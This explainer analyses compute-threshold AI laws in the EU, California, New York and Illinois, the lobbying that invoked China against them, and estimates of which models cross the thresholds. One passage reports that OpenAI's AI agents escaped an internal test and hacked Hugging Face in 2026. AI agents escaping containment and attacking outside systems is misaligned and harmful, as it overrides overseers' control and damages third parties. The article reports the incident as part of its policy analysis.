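# Do Compute-Threshold Rules for Frontier AI Weaken a Country's Position Against China?

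## What are compute-threshold rules, and what would it mean for them to cost a country its lead?

Compute-threshold rules are laws that place safety and disclosure duties on developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union has such a rule in its AI Act, published in 2024, and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, enacted their own in 2025 and 2026. The rules target "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, and mostly address rare but very large harms, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The US federal government has opposed the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the federal policy as removing obstacles, including burdensome regulation, to the United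 States winning the AI race, particularly against China.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

A model learns by adjusting its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, through additions and multiplications. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its training. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the threshold in the three states is 10^26, ten times higher. Both thresholds refer to total operations, though CSIS describes them in FLOP per second, the unit engineers use for a chip's speed.

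A developer can calculate this total in advance. Suppose it plans to run 25,000 chips for 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The run would use 25,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (1.04 × 10^7), or roughly 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American threshold. The developer can also estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of that text. A model with a trillion parameters, all used on every token, would need about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP to train on 17 trillion tokens.

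Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers in large part because developers know from the training plan how much compute a model will use, while nobody can be sure what the model can do until someone has trained and tested it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

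Compute also roughly tracks ability, since more training with a given year's methods usually produces a more capable model. But the link is loose, and it changes as better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Cheaper hardware also brings more developers over a fixed threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, therefore describes an "initial threshold" that regulators should adjust over time and supplement with tests of capability. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one.

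In Europe, a model that passes 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The American statutes allow neither exception. They define any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

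### What the four laws require

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who bears the main duties | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, at any revenue | Large frontier developers: over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | Same as California | Same as California |
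| Main duties | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including adversarial tests; assess and mitigate systemic risks; secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments at each release; report to the state on risks from internal use | California's, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | California's, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit |
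| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
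| Dates | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The European rule is the broadest. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps the 10^25 threshold after the July 2026 amendments. *Article 55* requires providers of models in that class to evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or by satisfying the Commission some other way.

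Europe's maximum fines are also much larger. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at €15 million or, for companies with turnover above €500 million, at 3% of turnover, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. According to the European Commission, its AI Office can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. No American state has taken such a power, though the office says its first choice is to hold technical talks with companies.

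The three state laws share long passages word for word. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, California's, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its central requirement is that developers write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, address the risks they find, protect their models' parameters from theft, and handle danger from models they use only in-house. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It specifies little about how good the framework must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for this approach,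 in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the means to check it.

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has fewer obligations. When it releases a model, it must publish its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A model card, the technical summary that developers commonly publish with a release, is enough if it contains these items. The smaller developer must also report critical safety incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, respect whistleblower protections. In all three states, however, the clauses that set the million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

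Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment she had negotiated with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the earlier text with one built on California's, but cut the time for reporting an incident from California's 15 days to 72 hours. It also created an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements.

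Illinois went furthest. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, give it the unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of its report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties and whether its internal controls work. This is narrower than the safety audits of frontier models described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The section does not give the auditor a veto over a release.

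None of the three states requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file to operate there. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessments.

### The claim as a chain of causes

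The claim that these rules make a country lose its lead involves several causal steps. A rule makes a developer do work it would otherwise have skipped, or delays work it was going to do anyway. The extra work takes money, skilled staff or time. The loss is large enough that the developer's next model arrives later or is weaker than it would have been. Meanwhile, Chinese developers carry no equal burden, so they close the gap or win customers who would have bought the American product.

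The argument that compute-threshold rules erode a country's lead is serious, and it does not depend on anyone's good faith or on any particular estimate of compliance costs. Its advocates can say that the gap with China is short enough for a few weeks to matter, and that time lost on one generation of models may carry over to the next because models now help to build their successors. They can add that the duties fall on the very companies that hold the lead, since a high threshold is meant to cover those companies. They can also argue that the laws are growing more demanding. Within a year of California's statute, New York had shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois had added an audit, so today's burden may be a poor guide to the burden in five years.

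The argument depends on every link, and the first is weaker than it looks. The relevant figure is the marginal cost, which is the amount a rule adds to what the developer would have spent anyway. The California legislature noted in its findings for SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. If a company would have written a similar framework without the law, the law adds only the cost of the changes it requires.

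Weakening a lead is also very different from losing it. Suppose American models are six months ahead and a rule delays each release by two weeks. If the laboratory keeps working on its next model in the meantime, the public lead falls to about five and a half months and stays there. If each delay instead pushes back the start of the next generation, and a new generation comes every four months, the country loses six weeks a year and its lead is gone in a little over four years. The numbers are invented, but they show why delays accumulate when they hold up research and not when they only postpone publication. Of the state duties, only the transparency report is due at release. The developer must publish it "before, or concurrently with" the model, so a late report can hold the model back. Incident reports, the yearly review of the safety framework, the summaries of risk from internal use,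 the disclosure statements and Illinois's audit have their own timetables, and they take up staff time whether or not a release is near. The framework could also affect research itself, because it must cover the decision to use a model extensively in-house and the developer must follow it.

### Three meanings of "ahead"

People who argue about competitiveness often have different quantities in mind, and a rule can move one of them without touching the others.

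Lead time is the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. This is what people usually mean when they talk about a race, and it is the kind of lead that delays and diverted researchers would affect. It can be measured by the models companies have finished or by those they have released, but outsiders can compare only the released ones. A rule that made a developer hold back a finished model for a month would therefore shrink the visible lead without making the laboratory any less advanced.

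Computing capacity is a country's chips and data centres, and the electricity to run them. It determines how many large models the country can train and how many users it can serve. None of the four laws limits how many chips a company may buy or how large a training run it may start. California's statute includes a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Disclosure duties could reduce capacity only indirectly, by making investors less willing to pay for data centres.

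A country's lead can also mean its share of users and markets, measured by how many of the world's businesses and governments build on its models. A country can lose that share while its laboratories stay ahead. In an example unrelated to compute thresholds, CSIS records that on June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two of the most capable American models, both made by Anthropic. Such an order loses foreign customers at once but does not slow the laboratory's research. Europe's power to withdraw a model would work in much the same way, by removing a product from one market. A fall in market share would therefore not show that the laboratories had slowed down, and the rules could drive buyers towards Chinese models even while American ones remained months ahead.

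### Rules on models and rules on uses

People also blame compute thresholds for a different kind of law, which regulates how AI is used. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the Act, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The rules on systems ban some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, and class others as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists among the high-risk uses software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Colorado's law on automated decisions also regulates how AI is used.

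The high-risk rules apply regardless of training compute. A bank that scores loan applicants with its own small model can fall under them even if the model took a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP to train. The threshold duties apply to any laboratory that trains an enormous general-purpose model, even if no bank ever uses it. The two sets of rules impose costs on mostly different companies, and the high-risk rules affect many more of them, because any employer, school or lender with a relevant tool could be covered.

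Europe also has rules that are easy to mistake for the threshold rule. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Only the additional duties on systemic risk depend on the 10^25 presumption or on a decision by the Commission.

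An estimate of what the AI Act costs European businesses may consist largely of the cost of its rules on high-risk systems, which would make it weak evidence about the duties on frontier developers. The American complaint about a patchwork of state laws also mixes frontier rules with other AI laws. According to CSIS, state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, on a wide range of subjects. When Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, it was only the third state with a comprehensive law on frontier models.

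## Who argued that the rules would hand the lead to China, and what did the argument change?

The argument that regulation would hand the AI lead to China had its first big test in SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in early 2024. Investors, companies and members of Congress warned that it would help China, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Opponents repeated the warning against SB 53 in 2025 and against a federal executive order in 2026. Milder rules followed each time, but the executive order was the only case in which the decision-maker gave China as the reason.

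### SB 1047 and its opponents

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control.

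Venture capitalists were among the first to object that the United States had rivals. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), called the bill almost "an asymmetric warfare against ourselves", since adversary countries were not slowing down (Midha, 2024). He did not name China in that interview, but his firm soon did. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024, a16z (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, which made this "the worst time" to add burdens. The firm also mentioned that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, so it both knew the industry well and had a financial interest in the outcome.

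Khosla Ventures, another venture firm, centred its case on the race with China. Its article *How a California bill could have national implications in US’ tech race* argued that more advanced AI in Chinese hands was a much larger risk than "the small probabilities of sentient AI". If that is right, a safety bill could make Americans less safe even if it worked as intended. But the bill was not about sentient AI. Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, in which one of the bill's sponsoring organisations replied to critics, gave biological weapons and hacking as examples of the harm the bill was meant to prevent. A fair comparison would weigh the danger of a stronger China against those risks.

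On August 15, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto a state bill. According to Roll Call (2024), they stressed the bill's likely effect on open-source software. Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), raised China in a further letter to the speaker of the State Assembly. They wrote that the United States was ahead but that its lead was "by no means guaranteed", and that lawmakers had to take great care not to damage American innovation. They made this point near the end of the letter and spent most of it on other objections: that the science of testing models was too immature to write into law, that the bill would push developers away from open models, and that it would entrench the largest companies.

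OpenAI (2024) argued in an August 21 letter to Wiener that a clear federal framework, rather than a patchwork of state laws, would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". Nine days later, the technology trade group SIIA (2024) and its co-signatories told Newsom that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security".

### How the bill was supposed to help China

These opponents agreed that the bill would help China but disagreed about how. Midha and a16z said that it would slow American developers down. Evidence about costs and delays could confirm or refute this causal claim, but in 2024 its advocates had little such evidence. a16z cited a newspaper article for its statement that Chinese companies were catching up. Neither OpenAI nor Lofgren and Eshoo estimated how many weeks or months the bill would delay anyone.

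Another version of the argument was that developers would leave. OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would move out of California, and a16z warned of losing developers to other states and countries, including China. A move to another state would hurt California but would not help China, because the developer would still be in the United States. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* shows how easily a loss to California can be confused with a loss to the country. It describes such rules as a threat to American "hegemony in the AI race" and, a few lines later, says that Texas would welcome the companies that California drove out.

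It was also unclear whether a developer could escape the bill by moving. Gandhi replied that SB 1047 applied to every company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so the only way out was to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy. In the lawyers' letter, a16z argued instead that the bill's text contained no link to California and that the state could not constitutionally regulate developers elsewhere. If a16z was right, the easiest way out was a short move to another state.

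OpenAI and Khosla Ventures made a third argument, that regulation should come from the federal government. Both praised President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that the order used the same threshold of 10^26 operations that California later adopted. So neither company can have thought that a compute threshold was bad for the country in itself. Their argument has some force against fifty different state laws, which a developer would have to track and reconcile. It has much less force against the duties in any one law, which would take about as much work under a federal statute.

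### What supporters answered

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote to Newsom on the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener. It had asked for changes to an earlier version of the bill. Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought the burden on companies like itself was likely feasible, given the importance of averting catastrophic misuse. It listed the requirement to adopt safety protocols among the bill's benefits, and described it as similar to policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had. The letter does not mention China. But Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill, and its view that the burden was likely manageable directly counters the argument that the bill would slow American laboratories much.

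Wiener gave the same answer to Fortune (2024), calling his proposal a "light touch, basic safety bill". Fortune had listed the loss of the lead to China among his opponents' complaints.

Other supporters addressed competition with China directly. *SB 1047*, an essay in the Accountable AI newsletter, granted that it was a legitimate concern but pointed out that Chinese regulators already made developers of large language models pass extensive tests before deployment. It also argued that regulation of this kind would not scare off the big laboratories, because they saw the technology as a race for their survival as businesses and were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on it. The point about spending is persuasive in one respect, since companies with that much at stake will not abandon frontier models over a safety protocol. But the protocol could still slow them down, which would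 be enough to support the opponents' argument.

### The reasons in Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His message to the State Senate does not mention China or any other foreign country.

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the compute threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

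Newsom treated competitiveness as a domestic concern. He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. He also rejected OpenAI's argument that the federal government should handle these matters, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

The complaint about smaller models doesn't fit well with the idea that Newsom vetoed the bill to protect the lead over China, since addressing it would mean regulating more American developers. China may still have mattered to him in private, because a veto message gives only the reasons a governor is willing to state publicly. Several of the people lobbying against the bill had raised the issue. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, writes that Newsom "listened" to the eight House Democrats, who had called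 the bill's concerns hypothetical. If he did, their visible influence on his message is the demand for evidence.

### What California dropped in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a policy for frontier models. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which drew heavily on the group's report. The State Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 37–0, according to a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

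The new bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but removed most of what developers had disliked. The law firm ZwillGen lists the main cuts in its summary, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), and a16z's letter gives the size of the original fines.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety procedures before training | Required | Dropped |
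| Outside audit | Every year | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required | Dropped |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one if a model cost $100 million in computing to train. For a model that cost $1 billion, it would have allowed $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million in every case.

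OpenAI (2025) brought up China again in an August 2025 letter to California. It wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their US competitors with "inconsistent standards". It also asked readers to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. That comparison works only if the rules would impede innovation, which is the point in dispute.

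OpenAI's request was more moderate than its rhetoric. It wanted one set of duties instead of several, and it asked California to align with the standards that leading democracies were adopting, naming the European Union as well as the United States. Europe's rules are stricter than California's, and a company that thought safety duties in themselves would lose the race to China would hardly recommend Europe as a model.

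SB 53 partly achieved that. According to Brookings, it lets California accept compliance with comparable federal standards in place of duplicate filings. Anthropic endorsed the final bill, saying that it largely matched what the company already did. OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, but both kept pressing for a federal law that would override state laws. Some venture capital investors still worried that customers and funders would come to expect start-ups not covered by the law to produce the same paperwork.

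The cuts began to matter in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision, had escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official from the state's emergency services office told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the earlier bill would have started the state on mandatory audits. SB 1047 did include an audit requirement, which SB 53 lacks, though nobody can know how the earlier bill would have worked in practice.

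OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, responded to the incident by calling for a stronger SB 53. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, another of the eight House Democrats, told Mission Local they did not regret their opposition. Khanna still thought regulation should come from the federal government.

### How New York's bill shrank

New York followed a similar path in a few months. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same limits SB 1047 would have set for a $100 million training run. According to ZwillGen's summary, this version also required developers to adopt protocols for evaluating and mitigating critical harm, and to show state officials the unredacted protocols on request.

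The version Governor Hochul negotiated cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the rest with wording from SB 53. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Borrowing California's text is an obvious way to answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, which companies often made alongside the one about China. Federal pressure was also growing. In December 2025, the month Hochul signed the Act, Trump issued an executive order on a national policy framework for AI, and Brookings describes recent federal moves as attempts to penalise states that regulate AI on their own. These pressures may have influenced the negotiations, but they don't show that New York lowered its fines because of China.

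### The executive order that Trump put off

The best evidence that the argument changed a decision is the White House's last-minute cancellation of a signing ceremony. On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the start, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

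Trump told reporters that day that he had postponed the signing because he did not like parts of the text and thought it would get in the way. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken since the previous evening with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Fortune (2026) described lobbying against the order by technology billionaires. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, which might explain the delay but would not explain a change to the text.

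Trump signed a revised order on June 2. Fortune (2026) reported that day that it was unclear how much the text differed from the one he had turned down. The next day, Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, identified the main change. The May draft had asked developers to give the government access to a powerful model 90 days before release, and the new order asked for 30. For a company that releases a model every four months, this cut the access period from three-quarters of the time between releases to a quarter. The reviews were voluntary in both versions, so the argument about China did not turn a mandatory scheme into a voluntary one.

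*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law firm's summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), gives the details. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days, and then release it to selected "trusted partners" before everyone else. The order states that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. Developers face no penalty for staying out, although Levi and colleagues warn that those who do may find it harder to win government contracts.

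Training compute doesn't affect whether the order covers a model. The order would exclude a huge model with ordinary hacking skills but could include a much smaller one that was unusually good at breaking into computers. This is close to what Newsom wanted in 2024, when he asked regulators to look at a system's actual risks instead of the amount of computation used to train it. The drawback is that a developer cannot know in advance how a finished model will do on a secret test.

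Trump's change of mind in May is therefore evidence about the politics of the argument, and only loosely about compute thresholds. He still opens the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), with the same idea, crediting American leadership to the industry's talent and to his refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says opponents of AI regulation constantly invoke competition with China, and he expects them to do so against any attempt to strengthen the order. He counters that China caught up a great deal while its own AI rules were the most burdensome in the world.

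### Opposing safety rules while selling chips

Some people who oppose safety rules because of China also favour selling it advanced chips, and critics call this inconsistent. American companies have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals, as Sheehan notes, and selling chips narrows that gap. It seems odd to oppose a safety review for fear of losing the American lead while supporting the sale of hardware that China is short of.

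Trump is the most prominent example. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. Less than six months later, to protect the US lead, he postponed his own executive order. Sacks defended sales of a weaker Nvidia chip to China in 2025, while still at the White House.

Supporters of the sales reply that the two positions follow from one strategy. They argue that if Chinese developers cannot buy these chips, which are not Nvidia's best, they will buy from Huawei instead. Huawei will then use the money to improve its products and eventually compete with Nvidia around the world. Selling the chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software, and the revenue pays for American research. In their view, a safety rule burdens American companies and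 brings none of these benefits.

The reply works if "lead" means a share of the world's markets, because a person can consistently want American companies to sell more chips and face fewer rules. It is weaker if "lead" means how many months ahead the best American models are, because a Chinese laboratory can use the chips now, while the harm to Huawei would take years to show. Trump's remark in May was about whose models were ahead, so the charge of inconsistency has some merit in his case.

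This criticism has no force against people who never supported the chip sales, and it cannot settle whether anyone's argument about safety rules is correct. Someone who is wrong about chip sales, or insincere about China, may still be right that a particular rule slows developers down.

### Which changes came from the argument

The cut in the window from 90 days to 30 is the only change with a documented link to China. Trump postponed the draft, mentioned China when explaining why, and signed a version with the shorter window 12 days later. But he never said publicly which passages he disliked, and the people who lobbied him may have had other objections.

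Other edits to SB 1047 can be traced to a different argument. The bill would originally have set up a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue safety guidance. In August 2024, legislators removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had sought both changes on the ground that the science was too young for rigid rules, and it said that many of its proposed amendments were adopted.

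The documents on the veto, SB 53 and the RAISE Act show at most that the argument about China was one of several in a campaign whose backers got much of what they wanted. The people who made it nearly always combined it with complaints about start-ups, open models, legal liability or conflicting state laws, any of which could have produced the same results without it.

The argument also did not stop states from reviving requirements that had been dropped. New York restored the 72-hour deadline that California had given up, and Illinois restored the yearly outside audit. None of the three laws brought back the requirement to be able to shut a model down or the fines that rise with the cost of training. This history is evidence of what politicians were willing to enact, but not of whether the rules slow American developers down.

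## Which developers and models cross the thresholds, and are Chinese ones among them?

A rule can slow only the developers it covers. Several Chinese models have crossed Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP since 2024, but none has crossed the American threshold of 10^26, according to public estimates. For now, the main duties in the state laws apply to a handful of American companies. Few developers publish their training compute, so most of these figures are outsiders' estimates, and some could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

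### How outsiders estimate training compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training text, outsiders can apply the engineers' rule of six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

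Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. Many leading Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which announces a large model the Beijing company released in July 2026, describes 896 experts, of which 16 process any given token. Idle experts add almost no arithmetic, so the formula excludes them.

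DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because its technical report gives both numbers. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. V3 was also the base for R1, the reasoning model that set off a fall in American technology stocks in January 2025. A model well below both thresholds can evidently cause political alarm about China.

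Calculating training compute from total parameters instead of active ones can wrongly put a model above both thresholds. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the larger of its two models, V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and 33 trillion training tokens. The correct estimate, based on active parameters, is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Using total parameters would raise it to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the American threshold.

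### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out some of the computation used to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It also excludes everything after pre-training, where developers now do a lot of work.

For V4, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding. Each specialist learned from selected examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its score. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. The compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to estimate from outside because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, and developers rarely publish how many it made. According to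 *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's account of Moonshot's paper, the company trained nine such specialists for K3 and created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines in which a model can act) for training and evaluation.

The formula also omits the compute used to generate synthetic data, counting only the compute used to train on it. Developers increasingly use one model to write training material for another. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), on K3's predecessor, describes large-scale synthesis of examples in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks.

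Developers also run many experiments and abandon some training runs, so a company's total research compute can be much larger than the compute used to train the model it releases. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI separated the two when it compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, using the firms' financial figures and its own estimates of the compute used in their final training runs.

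The laws count compute that the formula leaves out, and they don't all list the same activities. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. California's statute also counts later training but does not name synthetic data. Neither list mentions discarded experiments.

These differences hardly matter for a model far below a threshold. To bring V3 to the European threshold of 10^25, DeepSeek would have had to use twice as much compute on its later training stages as on pre-training. The differences do matter for V4-Pro, because later training equal to just over 3% of its pre-training compute would take it past that threshold. DeepSeek probably used more than that, since it trained a specialist model for every field and then added a final round of training by imitation.

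### How many models are over the thresholds

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP. The newest entries date from mid-2025. Sorted by developer, the list is mostly American:

| Country | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | OpenAI 8, Google 6, Anthropic 5, Meta 2, xAI 2, Inflection 2, Nvidia 1 |
| China | 4 | Z.ai 2, ByteDance 1, Huawei 1 |
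| France | 2 | Mistral 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco 1 |

The Chinese models are Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25), Z.ai's GLM-4 (1.2 × 10^25) and GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25), and ByteDance's Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10^25). Epoch AI rates three of these estimates as high-precision because it could calculate them from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For GLM-4-Plus, it had to infer the compute from the model's test scores.

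That inference works by plotting the scores of models with known compute and finding where the unknown model would fall on the curve. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which is above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. It overestimated DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of more than four. Overestimates would be expected for efficient developers, because a model that gets more ability out of each operation scores as if it had used more operations. Estimates from test scores are therefore least reliable for the Chinese models that people most want to know about.

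Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it. The true number of models above the threshold in mid-2025 could therefore have been from about 30 to more than 50, not counting models known only to their developers.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 figure is speculative, and Epoch AI's notes give a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may not have crossed the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is estimated at 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI gives no figure for several other strong models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judges them to be above 10^25.

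### The forecast for 2028

The number of covered models should grow quickly if the thresholds stay where they are. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast it from the state of the field in April 2025:

| Threshold | Models over it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

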